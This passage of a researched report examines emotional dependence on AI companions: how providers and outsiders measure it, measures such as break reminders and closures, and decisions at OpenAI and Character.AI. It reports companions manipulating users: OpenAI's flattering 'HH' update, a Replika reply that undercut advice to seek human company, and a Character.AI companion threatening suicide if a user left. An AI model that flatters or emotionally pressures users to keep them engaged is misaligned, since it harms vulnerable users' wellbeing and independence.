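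Results on the new version have not improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, gives scores of 0.961 for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.989 for the ChatGPT model it replaced, which means 3.9% of messages broke the rules, up from 1.1%. OpenAI did not find this difference statistically significant, and its experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies.

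In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the simulated conversations about emotional reliance. Astra also improved on a separate test for users under 18, which applies stricter rules. These results are still grades for replies to deliberately hard cases, and they can't show a trend from the 2025 scores because OpenAI has changed the test and warns against comparing scores across reports.

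### Measurements from outside

People without access to a provider's records can still learn something from users' public posts. On r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum that opened the day after ChatGPT launched, posts about emotional attachment began to rise almost immediately after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Researchers have since built a method for monitoring such posts that can detect the rise as early as October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem and around the time its own researchers were starting to look into it.

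The researchers already knew which trend would matter. In October 2024 they would have had to pick it out from everything else people were posting about. The data also consist only of posts, and nobody knows how many silent users each post represents. More posts about attachment could mean more attached users, or the same number feeling freer to talk about it. Forum posts can be a warning that something is changing, but they can't be used to calculate a percentage of users to compare with OpenAI's 0.15%.

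Outsiders can study dependence more closely by reading transcripts. Nguyen and colleagues had 114 conversations from 110 adults after excluding storytelling. Drawing on earlier research, they defined 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, by which they mean reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens a person's independence. They recorded harm separately. Five people labelled the transcripts, and the researchers then tested whether language models could reproduce the labels.

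At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 12 of the 114 conversations (10.5%), so at least five out of six conversations that contained one of the behaviours showed no visible harm. A provider that treated any single behaviour as dependence would have flagged nearly two-thirds of the conversations. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on behaviours that recur and combine, such as repeated requests for comfort from a user who has also stopped trusting their own judgement.

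Openly available models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one of the set-ups the researchers tried. This makes the models look slightly better than they are, since a provider would have to choose a set-up before knowing which one worked, and the examples of some behaviours came from very few people. Even so, a small companion company would find it hard to argue that it lacks the technology. It could run such models on its own computers, as the researchers did, without sending anyone's conversations to another firm.

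The transcripts also show how little data outsiders have to work with. Of the 303 users surveyed, 167 agreed to share their conversations, and people who are ashamed of their use may have been the least willing. Half of the histories with usable timestamps covered less than about two and a half hours from first message to last. Ruth's decline took months, so most of these records would have been too short to show it.

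The 63.2% and 0.15% figures count different things in different groups, so the gap between them is not evidence that OpenAI is hiding something or that companion apps are hundreds of times worse.

| What the figure counts | Share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have turned to AI for emotional support | About 25% | AI users in a US survey | Shi and colleagues |
| Exchanges involving emotional support | About 3% | Interactions on general chatbots | Shi and colleagues |
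| Possible signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% | ChatGPT users active in a week | OpenAI |
| Possible signs of heightened attachment | 0.03% | ChatGPT messages | OpenAI |
| At least one overreliance behaviour | 63.2% | Donated companion conversations | Nguyen and colleagues |
| An overreliance behaviour | 9.8% | Users' messages in those conversations | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Visible harm | 10.5% | Donated companion conversations | Nguyen and colleagues |

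Providers could also count complaints about dependence. A provider that received 500 in a year would know that at least some people were unhappy, but the total would leave out contented users and users who can't admit to a problem.

### False alarms and the choice of threshold

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when its target is rare. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

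Suppose the hypothetical provider from the earlier example has one million subscribers who each pay $10 a month, and its 10,000 dependent users make up 1% of them. The provider's detector gives each subscriber a score, and the provider sets the minimum score for flagging someone. The detection rates here are also hypothetical.

| Threshold | Dependent users flagged | Other users flagged | False alarms among those flagged | Apparent prevalence | Yearly revenue from flagged users |
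|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 (90%) | 49,500 (5%) | 85% | 5.9% | $7.0m |
| Medium | 7,500 (75%) | 9,900 (1%) | 57% | 1.7% | $2.1m |
| High | 5,000 (50%) | 1,980 (0.2%) | 28% | 0.7% | $0.8m |

At the low threshold, the detector finds nine in ten dependent users and wrongly flags one in twenty of the rest. Because the rest outnumber dependent users by 99 to one, most of the people it flags are not dependent. The share of wrong flags rises as dependence gets rarer. If only 0.15% of subscribers were dependent, 97% of flags would be wrong at the low threshold and 73% at the high one.

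The measured prevalence in the same million people can therefore be 5.9% or 0.7%, when the true prevalence is 1%. The provider could cut its published figure by almost nine-tenths by raising the threshold, without helping anyone.

A high threshold for flagging users as dependent would protect the provider's revenue. If a quarter of flagged users cancelled after the provider contacted them, it would lose about $1.8 million a year in subscriptions with the low threshold and about $200,000 with the high one. The high threshold would also make the company look safer, but it would leave another 4,000 dependent users without help.

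A provider with good intentions might also choose the high threshold. About 85% of the revenue at risk under the low threshold comes from people who are not dependent and may resent a message suggesting that they are. The best threshold also depends on what the provider does when it flags someone, since a mistaken reminder does much less harm than a mistaken account closure. An outsider who knows only the threshold can't tell whether the provider chose it to avoid bothering users or to protect its revenue.

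Publishing the detector's error rates would help, because anyone could then correct the apparent prevalence:

P = (S − E) / (D − E)

The true share of users who are dependent is P = (S − E) / (D − E), where S is the share of all users flagged, D is the share of dependent users the detector flags, and E is the share of other users it wrongly flags. With the low threshold, P is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%, which is correct.

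However, the correction is sensitive to small errors in E. If the provider believed that E was 5.5% when it was really 5%, the formula would give a prevalence of 0.4%, omitting more than half of the dependent users. OpenAI notes that small differences in measurement can significantly change its own estimates, but it published no error rates with its 0.15% figure.

A second check can reduce the false alarms. Suppose the provider asked everyone flagged at the low threshold a few questions about sleep, work and attempts to cut down, and everyone answered. If the answers identified 80% of the dependent users in this group and wrongly picked out 10% of the others, the provider would be left with 12,150 people, about 59% of them dependent. It would still find 7,200 of the 10,000 dependent users, far more than with the high threshold alone. Waiting to see whether the detector flagged someone again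 the next week would help less, because a contented user who chats a lot would probably trigger it for the same reason each time.

### What only the provider can find out

The error rates are hard for anyone to establish because there is no independent record of who is dependent. A provider could hire clinicians to interview a sample of users, but the clinicians would first have to agree on a definition of dependence, and the people the detector missed would be very hard to find. With the low threshold in the example, the detector misses 1,000 dependent users among more than 940,000 people it hasn't flagged. Clinicians who interviewed 1,000 of those people at random would expect to find about one dependent user.

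But only the provider can draw that sample. It can also follow the same people for a year to see whether those who were flagged got better. Companies routinely test changes on randomly chosen users, so the provider can study causes too. If it made its companion less likely to prolong conversations for a random half of its heavy users, and asked all of them about loneliness and sleep three months later, it would learn more about cause than the OpenAI and MIT experiment could. Outside researchers can run small trials with volunteers, but they would struggle to recruit thousands of people who already chat for hours a day.

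Outsiders can test a chatbot's replies without the provider's help. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted conversations through GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models and automatically graded 2,100 replies. The models barely differed in how well they kept appropriate boundaries with the user. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice. The researchers needed only the paid access that any software developer can buy.

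OpenAI's recent safety reports cover the part of the problem that outsiders can most easily investigate, although OpenAI can use real conversations to build harder tests. Only the company's own records can show what share of users are dependent and whether that share is rising.

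## What providers do when they find dependent users

A provider that thinks Ruth has become dependent can remind her to take a break, train the companion to stop encouraging an exclusive bond, or refer her to other people. It can go further and restrict the companion's memory or romantic role-play, limit her time, or cut off her access. Most known examples of these measures apply to all users or all minors, and few target adults the provider has identified as dependent.

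### Break reminders

Break reminders appear after a long session, and users can usually dismiss them and carry on as before. ChatGPT shows them to teenagers who have been chatting for a long time, according to OpenAI. They cost almost nothing to build. Some designs make carrying on slightly harder. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists several from earlier research, including a message that interrupts after 20 minutes to ask whether the user wants to exit, a breathing exercise, and an instruction to rotate the phone three times.

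No published trial appears to have tested whether break reminders reduce dependence on a chatbot. The closest comparison is a study of short-video apps, *Can't Stop* (2026), which compared the screen-time pop-ups that platforms already use with friction that builds up gradually as a person scrolls. The pop-ups did better on responsiveness and in participants' ratings, perhaps because people already knew them. But the study measured how long people took to stop scrolling, which is weak evidence of whether they would be sleeping better three months later.

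Reminders would probably work less well on a companion than on a video feed, because a companion may answer Ruth's goodbye with a question that keeps her talking. She would also see the same pop-up every night, and people get used to pop-ups.

Another kind of reminder tells users that the companion is not human. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and a colleague argue that this may do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot and could deepen the distress of those who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Their paper is an opinion piece, not a trial, but Ruth has never believed that her companion is human, so the reminder would probably teach her nothing.

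### Less affectionate replies

OpenAI says its models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT redirects some emotionally sensitive conversations to different models, and that some users complained this interrupted conversations they valued.

The best evidence on the effects of changing a chatbot's replies comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 British adults to chat with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of an openly available model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting its internal calculations. They randomly assigned each person to one version, with or without access to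 earlier chats, and to either emotional or political topics.

People who used a warm version of the chatbot became more attached than those who used a cold one. On 100-point scales, they were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, almost 3 points more reliant on the chatbot, and 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Across the trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependence may be forming. They estimated that warm replies produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

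The warm versions had no detectable effect on mental health or social life over the month, so the trial is better evidence that colder replies reduce attachment than that they prevent harm.

The study also suggests that colder replies may reduce engagement less than providers fear. Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. A provider that tested a colder companion for one day would overestimate how much users would miss the warmth.

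But a provider that made an extremely affectionate companion slightly less warm might make users more attached to it, because attachment was highest with the moderately warm version and lower with the warmest one. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

The trial's main limitation is that each participant had the same version from the start, so it didn't test what happens when a companion turns cold after months of affection, as Ruth's would. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year when an update made its replies more distant. The user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using the companion altogether, which a provider that looked only at hours of use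 would count as a success.

### Referral to other people

OpenAI designs its models to encourage teenagers who seem to need help to contact parents, teachers, counsellors or other people they trust. A referral loses the provider little business unless it works, since someone who finds support elsewhere may need the chatbot less. OpenAI does not report how many teenagers follow the advice.

A companion can also undo a referral in the same message. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had had romantic relationships with an AI companion as young adults. One, a Replika user, told her companion that she wanted to go out and talk to people instead. It agreed that she should, then added, "But until then, you always have me." This reply would have passed a test that checked only whether the companion recommended human company.

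### Limits on memory, romance and time

Limiting a companion's memory may do little to weaken attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made little difference to attachment, perhaps because the warm versions seemed much more personal than the cold ones even to people whose chatbot remembered nothing about them. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, however, felt that her companion cared about her because it brought up small details from days earlier.

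Users with a long chat history have more to lose from a memory limit. When Chai tested limiting visible chat history to the last 14 days, users objected that they went back to older conversations to reread and resume them. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which appears to draw on the same 16 interviews as Chen and Hiniker, breaks in continuity were a major source of conflict and break-ups. A memory limit may therefore do little to stop new users from becoming attached, while upsetting existing users enough to drive them away.

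Limits on romantic role-play are common for minors. OpenAI trains its models not to engage in it with users it believes are under 18, and Character.AI introduced a version for teenagers that restricted it. Replika went further in February 2023, when it removed erotic role-play without warning users, amid regulatory and safety concerns.

After Replika removed one feature, users could still talk to their companions, but many felt that they were talking to someone else. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users called their companions "cold," "hollow" and "lobotomized." Removing one feature can therefore feel like losing the whole companion. It is unclear whether anyone became less dependent, because Replika made the change for everyone and does not appear to have published what happened to dependent users afterwards.

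Time limits are easier to enforce than limits on affection, but the provider has to decide how much time to allow. Character.AI capped users under 18 at two hours a day before it removed their access to open-ended chats. That cap would not have interrupted Ruth even in June. A half-hour cap would have interrupted her, but also contented users, and she could have continued on another app.

Losing money is a large part of the harm that gambling does, so a cap on losses limits that harm directly. But an hour with an AI companion may harm one person and comfort another, so good results from gambling limits wouldn't show that time limits work for companion users.

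Providers can also limit use in order to sell more of it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants got a fixed number of free messages a day and used them up quickly whenever her companion started an argument, "and then you have to pay for more." Do and colleagues found seven cases in which platforms had reduced how much users could chat or how much of their history they could keep, five for commercial reasons and two for safety or legal ones.

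### What happened when Chinese companies closed their companions

Closing access is the strongest measure, and several Chinese companies took it in the summer of 2026, as new national rules on humanlike AI came into force. Tencent removed custom characters from its Yuanbao app in June. Alibaba gave Qwen users six days' notice that it would disable the characters they had made, and they also lost their past conversations, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). ByteDance gave Doubao users twelve days' notice, then three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before it deleted them.

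Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Other users complained to the companies, deleted the apps in protest, or uploaded their chat histories to rival apps to try to bring their companions back.

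The case of a user surnamed Chen is a better test of whether closure helps, because she seems to have been dependent. She had modelled a Doubao character on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it in about eight months, roughly 150 a day. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes her chatting as an addiction that made her cling to the past. When Doubao closed the feature, she grieved and kept looking for her companion. She joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang, and paid another company for a new version of the same man. None of it felt the same, and she said she would pay Doubao to reopen the feature.

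ByteDance also stood to gain from the transfer. It closed companions on a general app and directed their users to Maoxiang, an app only for AI characters and stories. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a Maoxiang companion who repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. A dependent user who accepted the transfer could have ended up with a more demanding companion than the one she had lost.

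Journalists tend to find the people who are most upset, so these cases can't show how common such reactions were. Do and colleagues provide a broader measure, though their data end before the Chinese closures. They listed 30 changes that disrupted users' relationships with AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026. For 19 of them, they analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used software to classify each post for signs of distress, then compared the results with earlier trends and with three unrelated forums.

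The table gives the immediate change in the odds that a post expressed each kind of distress. The last two columns give the additional increase when a change removed something that sustained the relationship, such as the companion itself or romantic role-play, and when the provider offered no practical help with the transition.

| Distress in posts | Average disruption | Extra if it cut into the relationship | Extra if there was no practical help |
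|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | +45.6% | No clear difference |
| Anxiety | +10.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | No clear difference |
| Loneliness | No clear change | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Depression | No clear change | +9.7% | +7.7% |

The alarming figures for suicidal expression describe language on forums, not suicide attempts. The average increase of 11.5% is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. Except for changes that cut off access to a companion altogether, the researchers included a change only if they could document a negative reaction from users, so they probably missed changes that people took calmly.

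Distress soon after losing a companion doesn't prove that the user would have been better off keeping it. People often feel worse at first when they give up something they depend on. After the initial jump, stress declined at an estimated rate that would have returned it to its earlier trend in about 15 days, slightly longer than the study followed people. Nobody appears to have measured whether dependent users were sleeping more or seeing more friends six months after a closure.

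How a provider withdraws a companion may matter as much as whether it does. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their feelings of loss, especially among the more attached. In their own data, practical help made a clear difference to the immediate reaction, but advance notice did not. Only 10 of the 30 changes came with adequate notice, and eight with practical help.

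But some of that help may reduce distress by letting the relationship continue. Do and colleagues count refunds, farewells and mental health resources as help, but also access to an older model and tools for moving a companion elsewhere. Access to an older model would comfort Ruth in the week her companion changed, but it would also let her keep chatting until three in the morning.

### What makes it easier to leave

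People who end the relationship themselves seem to cope better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts from five Reddit forums and found more signs of closure when users had chosen to leave. Users who thought a change could be reversed often got stuck trying to fix their companion. The difference may be partly because people leave when they are ready. Choosing to leave can still hurt. One married man deleted his companion because he was spending more and more time in its fictional world, and wrote that he felt empty and broken.

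Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said more about what had made leaving hard than about what would have made it easier. The Replika user decided to delete the app after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the companion's farewell, she said, "made me second-guess everything." A man who wanted to leave another app, Kindroid, kept going back because the characters' moving faces seemed lifelike. When a Character.AI user tried to break up with a possessive companion, it replied that it would kill itself if she left.

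Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions should accept a break-up gracefully, match the user's level of intimacy, and stop ending every message with a question. These changes would help people who have already decided to leave, with little risk to anyone else. They could also cost a subscription provider money, since the Replika user might have cancelled sooner.

Other users drifted away, including some participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* who realised over time that the relationship couldn't fulfil them as a human partner could. In *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), some left after platform changes altered their companion's personality, and one gave up on AI relationships after her last AI boyfriend "broke down". Training a new companion takes time and effort, which may give a dependent user a chance to stop, although Chen, the Doubao user, paid to start again.

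Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, reached similar conclusions from 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as probably relevant to teenagers. They recommend giving users control over what a companion remembers, letting them export their data, and offering emotional as well as technical support for leaving. Someone like Ruth might delete the app more readily if she could keep the conversations that got her through her divorce, but she could also load them into a rival app and continue there.

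Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest giving each companion a fixed lifespan from the start, so that users expect it to end and it can help them practise skills for human relationships before then. They have designed examples but have not shown that the idea works. Providers would also have to set a date on which they might lose each customer.

### Gentle measures and token ones

A provider that cared about Ruth would probably start with mild measures, perhaps suggesting a break, stopping the companion from prolonging her goodbyes, and encouraging her to call her brother. Ruth would see the same pop-up from a provider that cared only about her subscription, which could announce the same measures and then choose the wording and timing that made the fewest people leave.

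Strong measures don't reliably show good intentions either. Doubao closed its companions because the law had changed, and it left users a way to move to another ByteDance app.

Outsiders could tell the two providers apart if they knew what had happened to users afterwards. Suppose a provider tried a new measure on a random half of its 10,000 dependent users. If about half of each group were still dependent three months later, and every user answered the provider's questions, the estimated difference between the groups would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points, enough to detect a measure that helped only one user in thirty. An outside team that ran the same trial on 200 dependent volunteers could be off by 14 points and would probably miss that effect.

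The comparison would also have to include distress, because otherwise a measure that cut use by making people miserable would look like a success. OpenAI, Replika and Character.AI do not appear to have published such a comparison for any of their measures.

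## How companies decide when safety reduces use

Without such results, outsiders can judge a provider only by what it has done when a safer product meant less use. The fullest records of such decisions are from OpenAI and Character.AI. Release dates, executives' posts and court filings are public, but much of what is known about events inside OpenAI comes from employees' accounts, and some claims about both companies are allegations in lawsuits.

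### OpenAI starts counting returns

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told The New York Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to count users by the hour, day, week and month. He said some colleagues didn't see why this mattered, because until then they had cared about whether their research demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

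OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Most users probably do return because they find it useful, since someone who gets bad answers will go elsewhere. But Ruth also comes back every day, and a return rate would not distinguish her visits in June from those of someone who asks for a recipe.

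A company that measures success by daily users has little reason to prolong Ruth's conversations, but it has a reason not to help her leave. The same is true of a company that charges a flat subscription.

### The April 2025 update

That spring OpenAI's engineers made many versions of an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving these versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. Four employees told The New York Times that users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it each day.

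Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and objected that it did too much to keep conversations going and gave too much praise, according to one of the team's members. Three employees said the team set up a discussion channel about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to seek approval by telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI still released HH to everyone on Friday 25 April.

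The Times does not name the person who made the final decision, though Turley was overseeing the update. The tone team could object but couldn't stop the release.

Managers had some reason to discount the objection, because it rested on a small team's impression and they had data from real users. But they lacked better evidence partly because of OpenAI's own priorities. For two years the company had measured how often users returned, yet it still had no finished test for sycophancy, while its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of a warm chatbot fades with use, so the A/B test may also have favoured HH if it was short.

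Users soon ridiculed HH, which had told one of them that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the model. Staff found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked, so training had favored the same behavior as the return rate did.

Two days of public ridicule led OpenAI to reverse the update, which its own experts had been unable to bring about. But the reversal is weak evidence that OpenAI was worried about dependence. The people who complained disliked the flattery, and someone who had come to rely on it had little reason to object. OpenAI also went back to its late March version, which was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, but the company didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

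### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. By then the company had completed its study with MIT, been embarrassed in April, and received emails from users describing extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT researchers also found a large improvement, but GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots, the problem closest to dependence.

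OpenAI had planned to shut down GPT-4o at the same time. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that users protested, and that within days Altman said paying customers could keep the model. He said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, it spared some attached users a sudden loss, but only those who paid. A free user as attached as Ruth would have had to subscribe to get her companion back, so the decision looks at least partly commercial.

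In October Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to four people with access to the company's internal messages. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

The memo doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted a more addictive product, since faster answers or better search results could also bring people back. The Times reports only one of the goals, and others may have concerned safety. Outsiders would worry less about a target for daily users if the company also set a limit on the share of users who showed signs of emotional reliance. OpenAI was already estimating that share.

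That month Altman said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that customers would soon be able to choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly". This gives adults the product they want, but it also lets someone who is already dependent choose the version they will find hardest to leave.

### Erotic conversations and the wellbeing council

OpenAI also said in October 2025 that it would soon let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. In 2021 it had banned developers from using its technology for adult content, after a dispute over Replika, then a customer. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Some OpenAI employees thought it was too risky to keep supplying Replika, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. The two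 companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm from chatbots that keep people coming back had been foreseen.

OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts on mental health and human-computer interaction how erotica might affect users' wellbeing. But it announced the feature before the council answered. The Times's account, from November 2025, also ends before the council answered, so it doesn't show whether the advice made any difference. The council would be a check on OpenAI if it could delay or block a feature. If it can't, OpenAI could publish the council's advice so that outsiders would know when the company had overruled it.

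### GPT-4o's retirement

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates at about 100,000 people. That percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because it also counts free users, who could not. If about 3% of users paid, in line with Contrary Research's figure for consumer AI, roughly one paying user in 30 still used GPT-4o every day.

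Retiring the model still cost OpenAI little. If all 100,000 people had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year in revenue, very little for a company that investors valued at $500 billion. Many probably stayed, since users could adjust the warmth of the newer models. OpenAI had dropped the same plan within days in August, and returned to it once few people were using the model.

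Some of the remaining users tried to rebuild GPT-4o on their own computers using the API, the connection OpenAI sells to software developers, where the old model was still available. Users who went to this trouble were probably among the most attached, so the retirement may have done the least for the people most likely to be dependent.

### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then the company would limit these users to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower the limit. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers.

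The company has given different explanations for the decision. Its announcement, which SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted, mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. Several families had also sued, including a Florida mother who said her 14-year-old son had taken his own life after becoming obsessed with one of the chatbots. But the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TIME that the lawsuits had nothing to do with the timing. He said that the Florida case began before he joined the company, and that new research on the risks of chatbots had contributed to the decision. The research may well have mattered, but the Florida lawsuit could still have influenced the decision even though it began before Anand arrived.

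The closure probably cost Character.AI less than it appeared to. About 10% of its 20 million monthly users were under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, so the closure affected about 2 million people. The company expected to end 2025 with revenue running at $50 million a year, or about 21 cents per user per month, which is less than half of the roughly 50 cents it spent on computing that year.

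If minors were like other users in spending and usage, the company would have given up about $400,000 a month in revenue and saved about $1 million in computing. Teenagers probably pay less than adults, which would make the net saving larger. But the cost of training models would not have fallen, and the company still had to pay to serve minors who stayed for other features. It also gave up future customers, whom investors might have valued highly. Even so, the closure is weaker evidence of credible self-policing than the loss of 2 million users suggests.

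Later figures don't isolate the closure's effect. By October 2026 Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, 8 million fewer than a year before. If the company counted minors correctly, they could account for only about a quarter of the fall. Revenue rose over the same period, partly because the company sold more advertising. Average daily use was 70 to 80 minutes in TIME's report and about 120 minutes in the bankruptcy declaration. Lighter users may have left, or the company may have calculated the two averages differently. Rijo notes that it is unclear from the declaration whether its figures date from before or after the closure.

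There is also little evidence of how well Character.AI enforced the closure. It had promised to finish within four weeks, but its chief executive later told the bankruptcy court that it took several months. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about its age checks the day after the announcement, and a year later state attorneys general were still demanding effective checks. This doesn't show how many minors got past the checks. The 10% figure may be too low, because a 15-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as an adult in the company's records.

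Even perfect enforcement would not have removed minors from Character.AI. The Kentucky Attorney General objected that the company had closed only one feature to them and opened a new one, Stories. Minors could also still use a feed of AI-generated videos, which TIME compared to TikTok's. They could no longer form an open-ended relationship with a character by text, but the company could still try to keep them coming back.

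Anand accepted that the change might drive people away: "if it means some users churn, then some users churn." He also said he was "pretty sure" the company would bring typed conversations back for minors once the technology was safer. He was no longer chief executive by the time Character.AI filed for bankruptcy.

### What the states asked for when Character.AI was sold

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for anyone who bought the app or its users' data. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) describes several of them. A buyer would need effective age checks and would have to remove characters that posed as therapists, doctors or lawyers. It could train models on chats only in ways users had agreed to, and if a user opted out of advertising on one device,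 it would have to apply that choice to all of the user's devices.

Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract Character.AI filed on 5 November contained none of the attorneys general's nine conditions on user data. The draft also specified that investigations by attorneys general would not count as a serious problem with the business.

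The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November went further, but mostly through the seller's promises. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that Character.AI's statements about users' consent, age checks and minors would all lapse when the sale closed. The buyer committed to no privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also required a court order that would let users' chats move without their further consent and would impose no duties on the buyer that it hadn't accepted.

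Users had little chance to judge the new owner. Smirks and Pangs was formed the day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). Character.AI then asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential. It later disclosed that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026).

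In late November a larger coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale, quoting Character.AI's privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), they were concerned that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or delete a user's data on request, and could pass the data to another company without telling anyone. The data would include risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged.

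Those scores show why a change of owner matters for policing dependence. The states' summaries don't explain what the scores measured, but a provider that checked its users for dependence would create similar records, and a careless new owner could use them to find the customers least able to leave. The states also complained that Character.AI had told bidders about its safety failures while the court knew less, so a potential buyer could learn more about the risks to users than the people trying to protect those users.

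Character.AI replied that it was transferring the chats so that people could keep using their accounts, not selling them to a data buyer. This argument is reasonable, because the company had said it would shut the platform down if it found no buyer, and all its users would then have lost their companions at once. Conditions strict enough to drive every bidder away could have caused a great deal of distress.

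The company made one concession. The states had asked the court to exclude at least children's conversations from the sale, and on 2 December *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* said that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to the buyer. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that more than 2.1 million of the more than 21 million US accounts are registered to minors. Chats from minors who registered as adults will still go to the buyer unless Character.AI can identify those users.

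### The price, and whether promises survive

Reported sale prices differ because they count different things. Smirks and Pangs opened with a $10 million cash offer, then won the auction with $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Non-cash items brought the winning bid to more than $32 million. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology and intellectual property, but not the app or users' chats. The two deals total just over $52 million, about a twentieth of Character.AI's 2023 valuation.

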